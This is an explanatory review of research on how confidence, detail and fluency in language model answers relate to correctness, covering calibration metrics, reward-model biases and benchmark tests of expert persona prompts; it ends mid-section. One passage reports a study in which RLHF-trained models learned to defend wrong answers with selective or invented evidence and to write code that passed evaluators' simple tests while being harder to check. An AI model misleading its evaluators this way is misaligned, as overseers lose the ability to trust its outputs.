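# Confidence and detail in language model answers, their relation to correctness, and the effect of persona prompts

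## How an answer sounds and whether it is right

People use large language models, computer programs that produce text in reply to text, to look up facts and ask for advice through products like ChatGPT. A model can answer the same question briefly or at length, with many reservations or none, and users can set the style with an instruction in the prompt. One common instruction is to answer as an expert in some field. Researchers have studied how closely an answer's confidence and detail are related to its correctness, and what changes when a user asks the model to answer like an expert.

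Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They explain its grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose a model replies, "Possibly Virgil van Dijk, but I'm not certain." Suppose the same model, told to act as a football analyst, replies, "Virgil van Dijk scored in the 83rd minute. Two goals down, the Netherlands moved their captain up from central defence, a standard adjustment for a side chasing a game, and his strength in the air turned a cross into a goal."

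Both replies are wrong because they name the wrong player, even though the short one is cautious and the long one includes a tactical explanation and the right minute (Weghorst did score in the 83rd). Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect "even if the contradiction is hedged". In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's revised set of 1,000 of these questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tell the grader to look only at the part of a reply that answers the question and to ignore extra information that does not contradict the reference. A reply such as "I don't know" counts as "not attempted", which is a separate category.

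### Accuracy, detail and fluency

Accuracy is the share of answers, or of single claims within answers, that are correct. It depends on whether the questions a model declines are counted. In the results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and correctly answered 19.2% of all questions, or 54.1% of those it attempted. GPT-4o attempted 97.0% and correctly answered 34.4% of all questions, or 35.5% of those it attempted. These 2025 scores are for models without web search; with search, scores on the test were close to perfect. Both measures matter when comparing prompts, because a prompt that makes a model stop declining can increase both right and wrong answers.

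Detail means the length of an answer and the number of specific, checkable claims in it. The analyst's reply about van Dijk has more of both than the hedged one. SimpleQA's grading ignores most of that detail, so the test is good for comparing answers across styles but poor for judging long answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to long replies with many facts. Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, which depends on grammar, word choice and the order of its points. A sentence can be equally fluent whether it gives the wrong name, van Dijk, or the right one, Weghorst.

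An experimenter can vary these features while holding the answer fixed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. After GPT-3.5 chose option A, velocity, the researchers prompted it for nine explanations of that choice, at three levels of certainty and three lengths. The shortest were single statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Across the multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 answered, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with about nine for the shortest. All nine versions give the same option, so they are either all right or all wrong, but readers' trust rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length.

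### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, a selection procedure picks one, and the program adds that token to the text and repeats the step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given an input $x$, as a product:

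$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

Developers train the model in two stages. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Then, in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Besides the user's question, the input $x$ usually contains a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation to set how the model behaves. A persona prompt, such as "You are a physics expert", tells the model who to be. It can appear in the system prompt or in the user's message. An expert persona is a persona prompt that tells the model it is an expert in a field.

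Because a persona prompt is part of $x$, it can alter every factor in the product, including those for the tokens that name the goalscorer and those that set the tone. The words "You are a football analyst" contain no information about who scored against Argentina. They might still make the right name more probable, if expert writing in the training text was more often correct, or they might change only the vocabulary. The formula allows either outcome, so finding out which occurs requires a baseline, meaning the same test run without the persona prompt.

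### Internal confidence, stated confidence and assertiveness

Writers on this subject use the word "confidence" for several quantities that can differ within a single answer.

Internal confidence is the probability that the model computes for its own answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short free answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". The probability of the full text would be a poor measure because it shrinks with every added token. If each token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, regardless of whether either is correct. Taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.9 for both answers,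 but the result still depends on both the model's choice of facts and its choice of words. Confidence can also be measured by asking the model the same question many times (100 in the study by Wei and colleagues) and counting how often the most frequent answer appears.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "80%", that a model gives to report how sure it is. Models normally give it only when prompted. Assertiveness is how certain the wording sounds, whether or not the answer states a confidence level. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) say that modal verbs, adverbs and similar markers convey assertiveness, and contrast "it is certain that" with "there is a possibility that". Researchers measure it by having people or another language model rate the text on a scale.

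The analyst's reply about van Dijk is highly assertive, but it doesn't state a confidence level, and a reader can't tell from it how confident the model was internally. Chat products do not normally display the internal probabilities, so ordinary readers can't check them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that good results on one of these signals do not transfer to another. For example, a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. Any report of a finding about "confidence" should therefore say which kind the researchers measured.

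### Measuring whether confidence matches accuracy

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin:

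$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0 is perfect. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also varies somewhat with the choice of bins.

Discrimination is a different property, the ability of confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its measure is the area under the curve, AUC (many papers write AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues count only pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. When two answers can have equal confidence, the standard form counts a tie as half, as in the genetics paper *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*:

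$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUC of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

Ten answers, six of them right, are enough to show how the measures behave when the stated confidence changes but the answers stay the same.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
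| 90% on all ten answers | 60% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |

If every answer is rated 90%, they all fall in one bin, and the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. If every answer is rated 60%, the gap is zero, but the ratings don't show which four answers are wrong. The mixed ratings also have no gap, because four of the five answers rated 80% are right, as are two of the five rated 40%. Their AUC is calculated from the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the other 10 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71.

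Real models can come close to the uniform rows. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B produced only eight different confidence values on a standard set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, and that more than half of the values were exactly 95%. With so few values, ties are common, and how a formula treats them can change which method looks best. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, which tested three models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones. When they trained one of these models with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell but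 its AUC did not rise, which is roughly what happens when a model goes from 90% on everything to 60% on everything.

For this reason, a low ECE alone is weak evidence that confidence helps a reader. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, for stated confidence, an internal signal and a behavioural signal based on consensus. But the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The pooled figures for each signal come from a different set of questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

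AUC has the opposite limitation. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. If a prompt raised the mixed ratings from 80% and 40% to 90% and 50%, AUC would stay at 0.71 while ECE rose from 0 to 0.10.

### What "separate from correctness" can mean

The statement that confidence or detail is separate from correctness can carry three meanings, and they call for different evidence.

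If confidence and correctness were uncorrelated, confident answers would be right exactly as often as hesitant ones, and AUC would be 0.5. Few of the measurements support this. Wei and colleagues found that accuracy on SimpleQA rose with the models' stated confidence but stayed well below it. The models were overconfident, but their stated confidence still gave some usable information about which answers were likely to be right.

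The correlation between stated confidence and correctness can also be weak. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence in four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence derived from the models' probabilities. At an AUC of 0.55, a reader who sees one right and one wrong answer, picks the one with the higher stated confidence, and tosses a coin when they tie would be correct 55% of the time.

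The remaining meaning is that a prompt can change how confident or detailed the answers are without changing their accuracy. This is the main claim that tests of persona prompts can check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. Across 30 models, they found that placing cues such as criticism or approval before the question could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal probabilities. They compared stated confidence with internal confidence, so the result does not by itself establish that accuracy stayed the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of a mechanism. It examined activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to its output, and found that the pattern that tracks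 accuracy is almost unrelated to the pattern that tracks stated confidence. The researchers could raise or lower stated confidence by altering the activations directly.

Confidence can correlate with correctness even if a prompt can change how confident the answers are. In the shift from 80% and 40% to 90% and 50%, the prompt raises confidence by ten points on every answer and accuracy stays at 60%, but the more confident answers are still right more often than the less confident ones. The correlation compares different answers under one prompt, whereas the prompt's effect is found by comparing answers to the same questions under two prompts. A reader usually has one answer, from a product whose system prompt they cannot see, and cannot tell whether an assured tone reflects an easy question or an instruction to sound assured.

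The claim that a persona prompt leaves accuracy unchanged also needs a margin of error. If two prompts are each tested on a separate random set of 1,000 questions, and accuracy is near 55%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about four percentage points. Testing both prompts on the same questions usually narrows the margin, but a test of that size can still miss a small gain or loss from the persona.

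## Why training can separate wording from accuracy

The effect an expert persona could have on accuracy depends on what the model learned in training and how much of that knowledge it already uses under a neutral prompt. According to the imitation argument, a persona prompt selects a kind of writer to imitate, so it changes the style of an answer but cannot supply facts the model never learned. According to the elicitation argument, experts' writing is more often correct, so imitating an expert can lead the model to use knowledge it leaves unused under a neutral prompt.

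### The imitation argument

A language model first learns from text by many kinds of writers, including physicists and people who half remember school physics. To predict the next token well, it has to pick up on who is writing, because a journal article and a forum post continue the same sentence in different ways. A persona prompt such as "You are a physics expert" supplies that information directly, and can make technical vocabulary, longer explanations and an assured tone more probable from the first token of the answer.

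The style of expert prose recurs across a huge number of documents, so a model can reproduce it on any topic, even one it has learned nothing about. A fact such as a person's birthday cannot be inferred from a pattern, so the model can only guess if the date was missing from its training text.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on errors about facts such as birthdays from the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. A high share suggests that many more facts are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find others. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model after only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The limit assumes a roughly calibrated model and would not apply to one that always declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues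 also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. A persona prompt calling the model a biographer would not have added the correct date to its training text.

Training a model on another model's answers is a stronger intervention than a prompt, and an early study of it supports the imitation argument. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained to imitate proprietary ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions much more than their factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitations from the originals, despite clear differences in ability. If the open models had already contained a lot of accurate knowledge missing from their answers, training them to imitate a better-informed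 model should have made their answers more accurate.

### The elicitation argument

Training text contains mistakes, and some writers make more of them than others. Kalai and colleagues list these mistakes among the causes of wrong answers, since models can reproduce common misconceptions. Where many people believe something false, a model may have learned both the popular error and the specialists' correction. A persona prompt can then shift the model's answer from one towards the other without adding a fact.

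A simple model shows how large the gain could be. Suppose that a model's answers are a mixture of what experts and other writers would say, with weight $w$ on the experts, and that experts are right with probability $a_E$ and others with probability $a_N$:

$$\text{accuracy} = w\,a_E + (1-w)\,a_N$$

A persona that raises the weight on experts from $w$ to $w'$ improves accuracy by $(w'-w)(a_E-a_N)$. In each hypothetical case below, the expert persona raises this weight to 90%.

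| Case | Experts right | Others right | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt puts 30% weight on experts | 90% | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Neutral prompt puts 85% weight on experts | 90% | 50% | 84% | 86% |
| The model never learned the fact and guesses | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The persona adds 24 points if the neutral prompt draws mostly on non-experts, but two if post-training has already moved the model towards expert answers. A test with 1,000 questions per prompt could easily miss a two-point gain. Chat products may be closer to this second case, because post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues note. The elicitation argument is therefore strongest for models without post-training and for questions with a popular wrong answer.

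Prompts can also elicit ability by changing how much a model writes before it answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model got 12.2% right when it had to answer immediately and 54.8% when the prompt told it to reason step by step. The same change made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (71.8% and 71.0%). Writing more helped when the model could work out the answer, but did little when it mostly had to recall it. An expert persona might raise accuracy in the same way if it led a model to show its working, though a direct instruction to reason step by step would do so without the persona.

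### What the arguments predict

| Persona and question | Imitation argument | Elicitation argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona, fact that the model never learned | No gain, more assured wording | No gain |
| Expert persona, fact that the model learned alongside a common error | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Low-knowledge persona, fact that the model learned | Loss, if the model imitates ignorance as well as style | Loss |

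A fall in accuracy under a low-knowledge persona, such as "You are a young child", fits both arguments. It shows that a persona can make a model answer less accurately than it is able to, but not that an expert persona would improve its answers. A better test is to compare an expert persona with the baseline on questions that the model sometimes gets right. The elicitation argument also predicts that the persona's field should matter, so a physics persona should help more with physics questions than a law persona would.

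*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides some evidence from five models that are now several generations old. One instruction asked for complex language and technical terms "as if you are an expert", and another asked for a cautious, uncertain answer "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that more complex answers were less likely to contain factual errors, which favours the elicitation argument.

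However, the answers written as if by someone unfamiliar with the topic also contained fewer factual errors than the baseline. They tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Refusals, which the analysis excluded, rose from 3.5% to 24%. Counting answers with errors is therefore a poor test of how a persona affects a model's knowledge, because a model can lower the count by writing less. The instructions set tone and vocabulary as well as the role, and the researchers who wrote them also checked the answers.

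### Why scoring encourages guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that models that have not learned a fact often guess instead of replying "I don't know" because developers optimise them for tests on which guessing improves scores.

Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average, while declining scores 0. Any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, and declining is the better choice. Under this rule, guessing and declining have the same average score when the guess has a 75% chance of being right, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

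Kalai and colleagues generalise this to any confidence threshold $t$ by setting the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$. For a guess with probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p > t$$

A confidence threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The researchers propose stating the threshold and penalty in the instructions of the tests developers already use, so that models can use them when deciding whether to answer. They doubt that separate tests for invented facts would be enough while the main leaderboards still favour guessing.

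The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 34.4 points per 100 questions and Claude Opus 4 scores 19.2 if there is no penalty for wrong answers. But GPT-4o got 62.6% of the questions wrong, compared with 16.3% for Claude Opus 4, which declined most questions. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 scores 2.9 and GPT-4o scores −28.2. Neither model was working under a penalty, so the recalculation shows only how the rule affects the ranking.

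Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a model scores answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Right-or-wrong grading also favours specific answers. If a question asks for the birthday of someone born in autumn, "September 30" might earn the point, but "sometime in autumn" earns nothing even though it is true.

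This is a calculation about incentives, and the paper does not compare models trained under the two rules. The calculation also does not explain an assured tone, because right-or-wrong grading would normally give "possibly Wout Weghorst" and "Wout Weghorst, without question" the same score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats training on human preferences as another source of false statements, separate from scoring. Tone can affect the reward in that training.

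### What human raters favour

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these choices and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The standard formula turns the difference between two scores $W$ into the probability that a person prefers answer $R_1$ to answer $R_2$ for a query $Q$:

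$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\bigl(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. A single score has to reflect everything that led people to choose one answer over another, such as facts, length or tone.

To find out what such judgements reflect, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowd workers to rate 900 texts for overall quality from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers produced a second set of 1,500 texts with instructions to vary the tone. In this set, quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity of language at 0.53 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Compared with the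 researchers' own checks, crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Asking raters to look for errors therefore does not fully remove the influence of tone.

The correlation has several possible causes. Good answers may sound more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The cautious instruction also produced many refusals, which raters disliked in themselves.

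*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets of human preferences that developers had already collected for training. It counted phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that weaken it, such as "maybe". Strengthening phrases were slightly more common in the answers that people rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Weakening phrases were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones.

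Raters in these datasets disliked hedging but did not reward explicit claims of certainty. This is compatible with the results of Hosking and colleagues, in which cautious answers received the worst ratings and the assertive instruction raised perceived quality only slightly. A model trained on such choices would learn to leave out words such as "maybe" more than to add words such as "certainly".

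Raters who reject hedged answers may, on average, be rejecting the less accurate ones. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers with strengthening phrases were right, compared with 32% of those with weakening phrases. Training does harm when it removes the hedge from a wrong answer without correcting the answer.

### What reward models favour

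Reward models can exaggerate the preferences of the people whose choices they are trained on. Zhou and colleagues gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The openings contained no answer, so the scores depended only on wording. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would correspond to a preference of more than 99% for the plain opening, far stronger than the modest preference in the human data. The comparison is rough because the human raters judged whole texts that differed in many ways.

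Leng and colleagues attached random confidence scores to answers from RewardBench, a test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with a confidence of 7 to 10 than to the copy with 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse one. When the researchers put low confidence on the better answer and high confidence on the worse one, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher reward far more often than before. Comparing identical answers isolates the effect of stated confidence, although few people write a confidence score at the end of a message.

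Length has a similar effect. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found across three datasets that RLHF relies to a surprising extent on making answers longer, and questioned how much of the apparent improvement was real.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In their example of jargon, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three model judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 pairs of answers.

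Across all the features, the automatic systems disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time and favoured the exaggerated version far more than people did. They also favoured lists, but people mostly agreed. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

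The people who labelled the training data showed some of these preferences too, but more weakly. When only one of two answers contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, and when only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. All four reward models were trained on this same data, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The result for vagueness complicates any claim that training favours detail. A vague answer in this study makes many broad statements instead of a few concrete claims. Reward models that favour vague answers encourage text that looks thorough but gives a reader less to check. Length and the number of checkable claims both count towards detail, and a reward model can increase one while reducing the other.

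Bharadwaj and colleagues also reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer contained the exaggerated feature. This cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left RewardBench scores almost unchanged. Disagreement over jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points, but disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly.

Public rankings built on votes are open to the same influence. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. In 2024 the site published an analysis that separates style from substance. An adjustment of this kind adds a term for style to the formula for the probability that model A beats model B:

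$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ measures features such as the length and formatting of its answer, and $\gamma$ is the average influence of those features on votes. A model that wins mainly with long, heavily formatted answers falls in the adjusted ranking. The adjusted ranking is still based on votes, though, and no one has checked the facts in the answers. The adjustment can also overcorrect, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more useful information.

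### Does the same training improve accuracy?

These biases alone do not establish that training on preferences improves the sound of answers and not their content, though some writers draw that conclusion. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models that learn to maximise perceived confidence and fluency "rather than factual accuracy". But suppose that a reward model gives two points for a right answer and one for an assured tone. Training then rewards both, and a model can improve at both. Tone will probably change across more answers, because a model can sound assured in every answer but can be right only where it has learned the fact or can work it out. Researchers have to measure separately whether accuracy rises.

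Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a case in which RLHF barely improved accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They trained another model of the same size to write programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

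After RLHF, evaluators' approval of the outputs rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness hardly improved. The evaluators also made more mistakes. With a reward model designed for the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model produced code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests.

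Even before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the answers to the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. When people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, their approval is a weak guide to correctness, and a model can get more approval by giving better arguments for the same answers.

Leng and colleagues provide a counterexample. They trained the Llama model in the usual way, with a reward model biased towards high confidence, before correcting that bias. The table shows Llama's accuracy before and after this usual training.

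| Test | Immediate answer, before → after | Step by step, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 12.2% → 11.0% | 54.8% → 73.9% |
| SciQ (science) | 87.3% → 91.1% | 85.6% → 87.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 71.8% → 76.4% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41.1% → 46.5% | 41.7% → 41.1% |
| Object counting | 48.3% → 49.1% | 54.0% → 63.4% |
| Professional knowledge | 48.0% → 50.5% | 42.4% → 46.4% |

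Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, by as much as 19 points, even though the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality. For a second model, Mistral-7B, the changes were mostly smaller than two points. Accuracy can therefore improve even when the reward model is biased towards confidence, but the size of the gain varies with the model and the task.

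The gains did not depend on the bias either. When Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones, the Llama model scored 77.0% on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, and its calibration error on that test fell. Developers can reduce the pressure towards confident wording without losing accuracy.

The largest gains came on mathematics and counting with step-by-step reasoning, where a model can work out the answer. Preference training of this kind does not supply a list of facts the model lacks, so much of the improvement probably comes from better use of what it had already learned. This is elicitation done by the developer before any user writes a prompt. In the mixture model, it raises the weight on good answers under a neutral prompt, so an expert persona has less to add. The persona can still change the vocabulary,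 length and tone of every answer.

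## Benchmark tests of whether expert personas make answers more accurate

A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known answers. Researchers test an expert persona by comparing the model's accuracy on a benchmark with the persona to its accuracy without it, which is the baseline. The first reports on expert personas, from 2023, were favourable, but they measured different things and some had no baseline.

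### The first favourable reports

ExpertPrompting, a method that Xu, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to write a description of a distinguished expert for each request. The answering model then responds as that expert. According to *mimeo* (2026), a paper on turning experts' published work into instructions for models, GPT-4 judged these answers better than ordinary ones. Automatic judges often score jargon more highly than people do, so this result does not show whether the expert answers contained fewer errors.

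Kong, Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and reported gains in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023). *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve datasets from that work, half of them mathematics word problems. The roles included a coin, for a task about coin flips. A coin has no expertise, so any gain from that role must have another cause. Role-play prompts may lead a model to write out its reasoning, which can greatly raise accuracy on mathematics even without a persona.

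Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues compared roles with each other in *In-Context Impersonation* (2023). As *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) summarises it, telling a model to act as an expert in the field or as a child changed the knowledge it showed in question answering and in bandit tasks, where a player learns by trial which option gives the highest reward. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that the study had no run without a persona. Without that baseline, a higher score for the expert than for the child could mean either that the expert role helped or that the child role hurt.

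Luz de Araujo and colleagues found similar gaps when they reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of these tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which one. In one paper, a stronger model further processed the persona answers, so the comparison was unequal.

### Large sets of roles compared with no role

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles against a proper baseline on nine open models from four families. Of these roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer"), and others gave it to the person the model was talking to. The 2,410 questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, and were balanced across 26 subjects, including law, medicine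 and physics.

None of the roles made answers significantly more accurate than a prompt with no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, did only 0.4 percentage points better than roles that didn't, such as a doctor. Prompts that described the listener did slightly better than prompts that described the model, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from imitating an expert.

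Zheng and colleagues also found that choosing the best role for each question, with the answers known, would raise accuracy significantly. Chance produces much the same pattern, so this gain doesn't show that the right persona draws out hidden knowledge. If a model guessed independently under each of ten prompts on a four-option question, at least one guess would be right 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$). Real answers under different roles are far from independent, which makes the effect smaller, but 162 roles still give many chances for a lucky correct answer. If the right role drew out knowledge in a regular way, it should be possible to predict which role suits which question. The researchers trained classifiers to do this, but most of their selection methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5-72B they did worse.

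Any change in wording can shift a model's accuracy, so a difference between a persona and the baseline may not be due to the role. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for this by comparing 162 personas with a neutral one, "a helpful assistant", and 29 paraphrases of it. Their list of 162 differs from that of Zheng and colleagues and includes demographic groups, ideologies and political figures as well as professions. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

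The paraphrases mostly scored close to the baseline, while the other personas' scores varied much more. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's best and worst personas were 38.56 points apart, and the worst was "a person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three datasets, the gap was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 but only 4.58 for GPT-4. A persona can therefore change accuracy more than rewording does, at least in some models.

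That influence did little to improve accuracy for the expert personas in this study. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all the settings by accuracy on the subjects closest to each profession, averaging across models, with 1 as the best rank.

| MMLU questions | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
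| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

The best expert persona beat the baseline in three of the four subjects, but the average expert did so only in psychology, where "psychologist" was the only expert tested. The average is the fairer guide because someone writing a prompt has to choose a role before seeing the results. Over all of MMLU, a prompt with no persona ranked first, and the average law persona ranked 75th. Ranks do not show the size of a difference, and when many settings score almost the same, a tiny drop in score can lower a setting's rank by dozens of places.

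### The Wharton test

Both of those studies relied heavily on MMLU, where strong models have less room to improve. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a December report from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, used harder questions. It tested six commercial models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash from Google.

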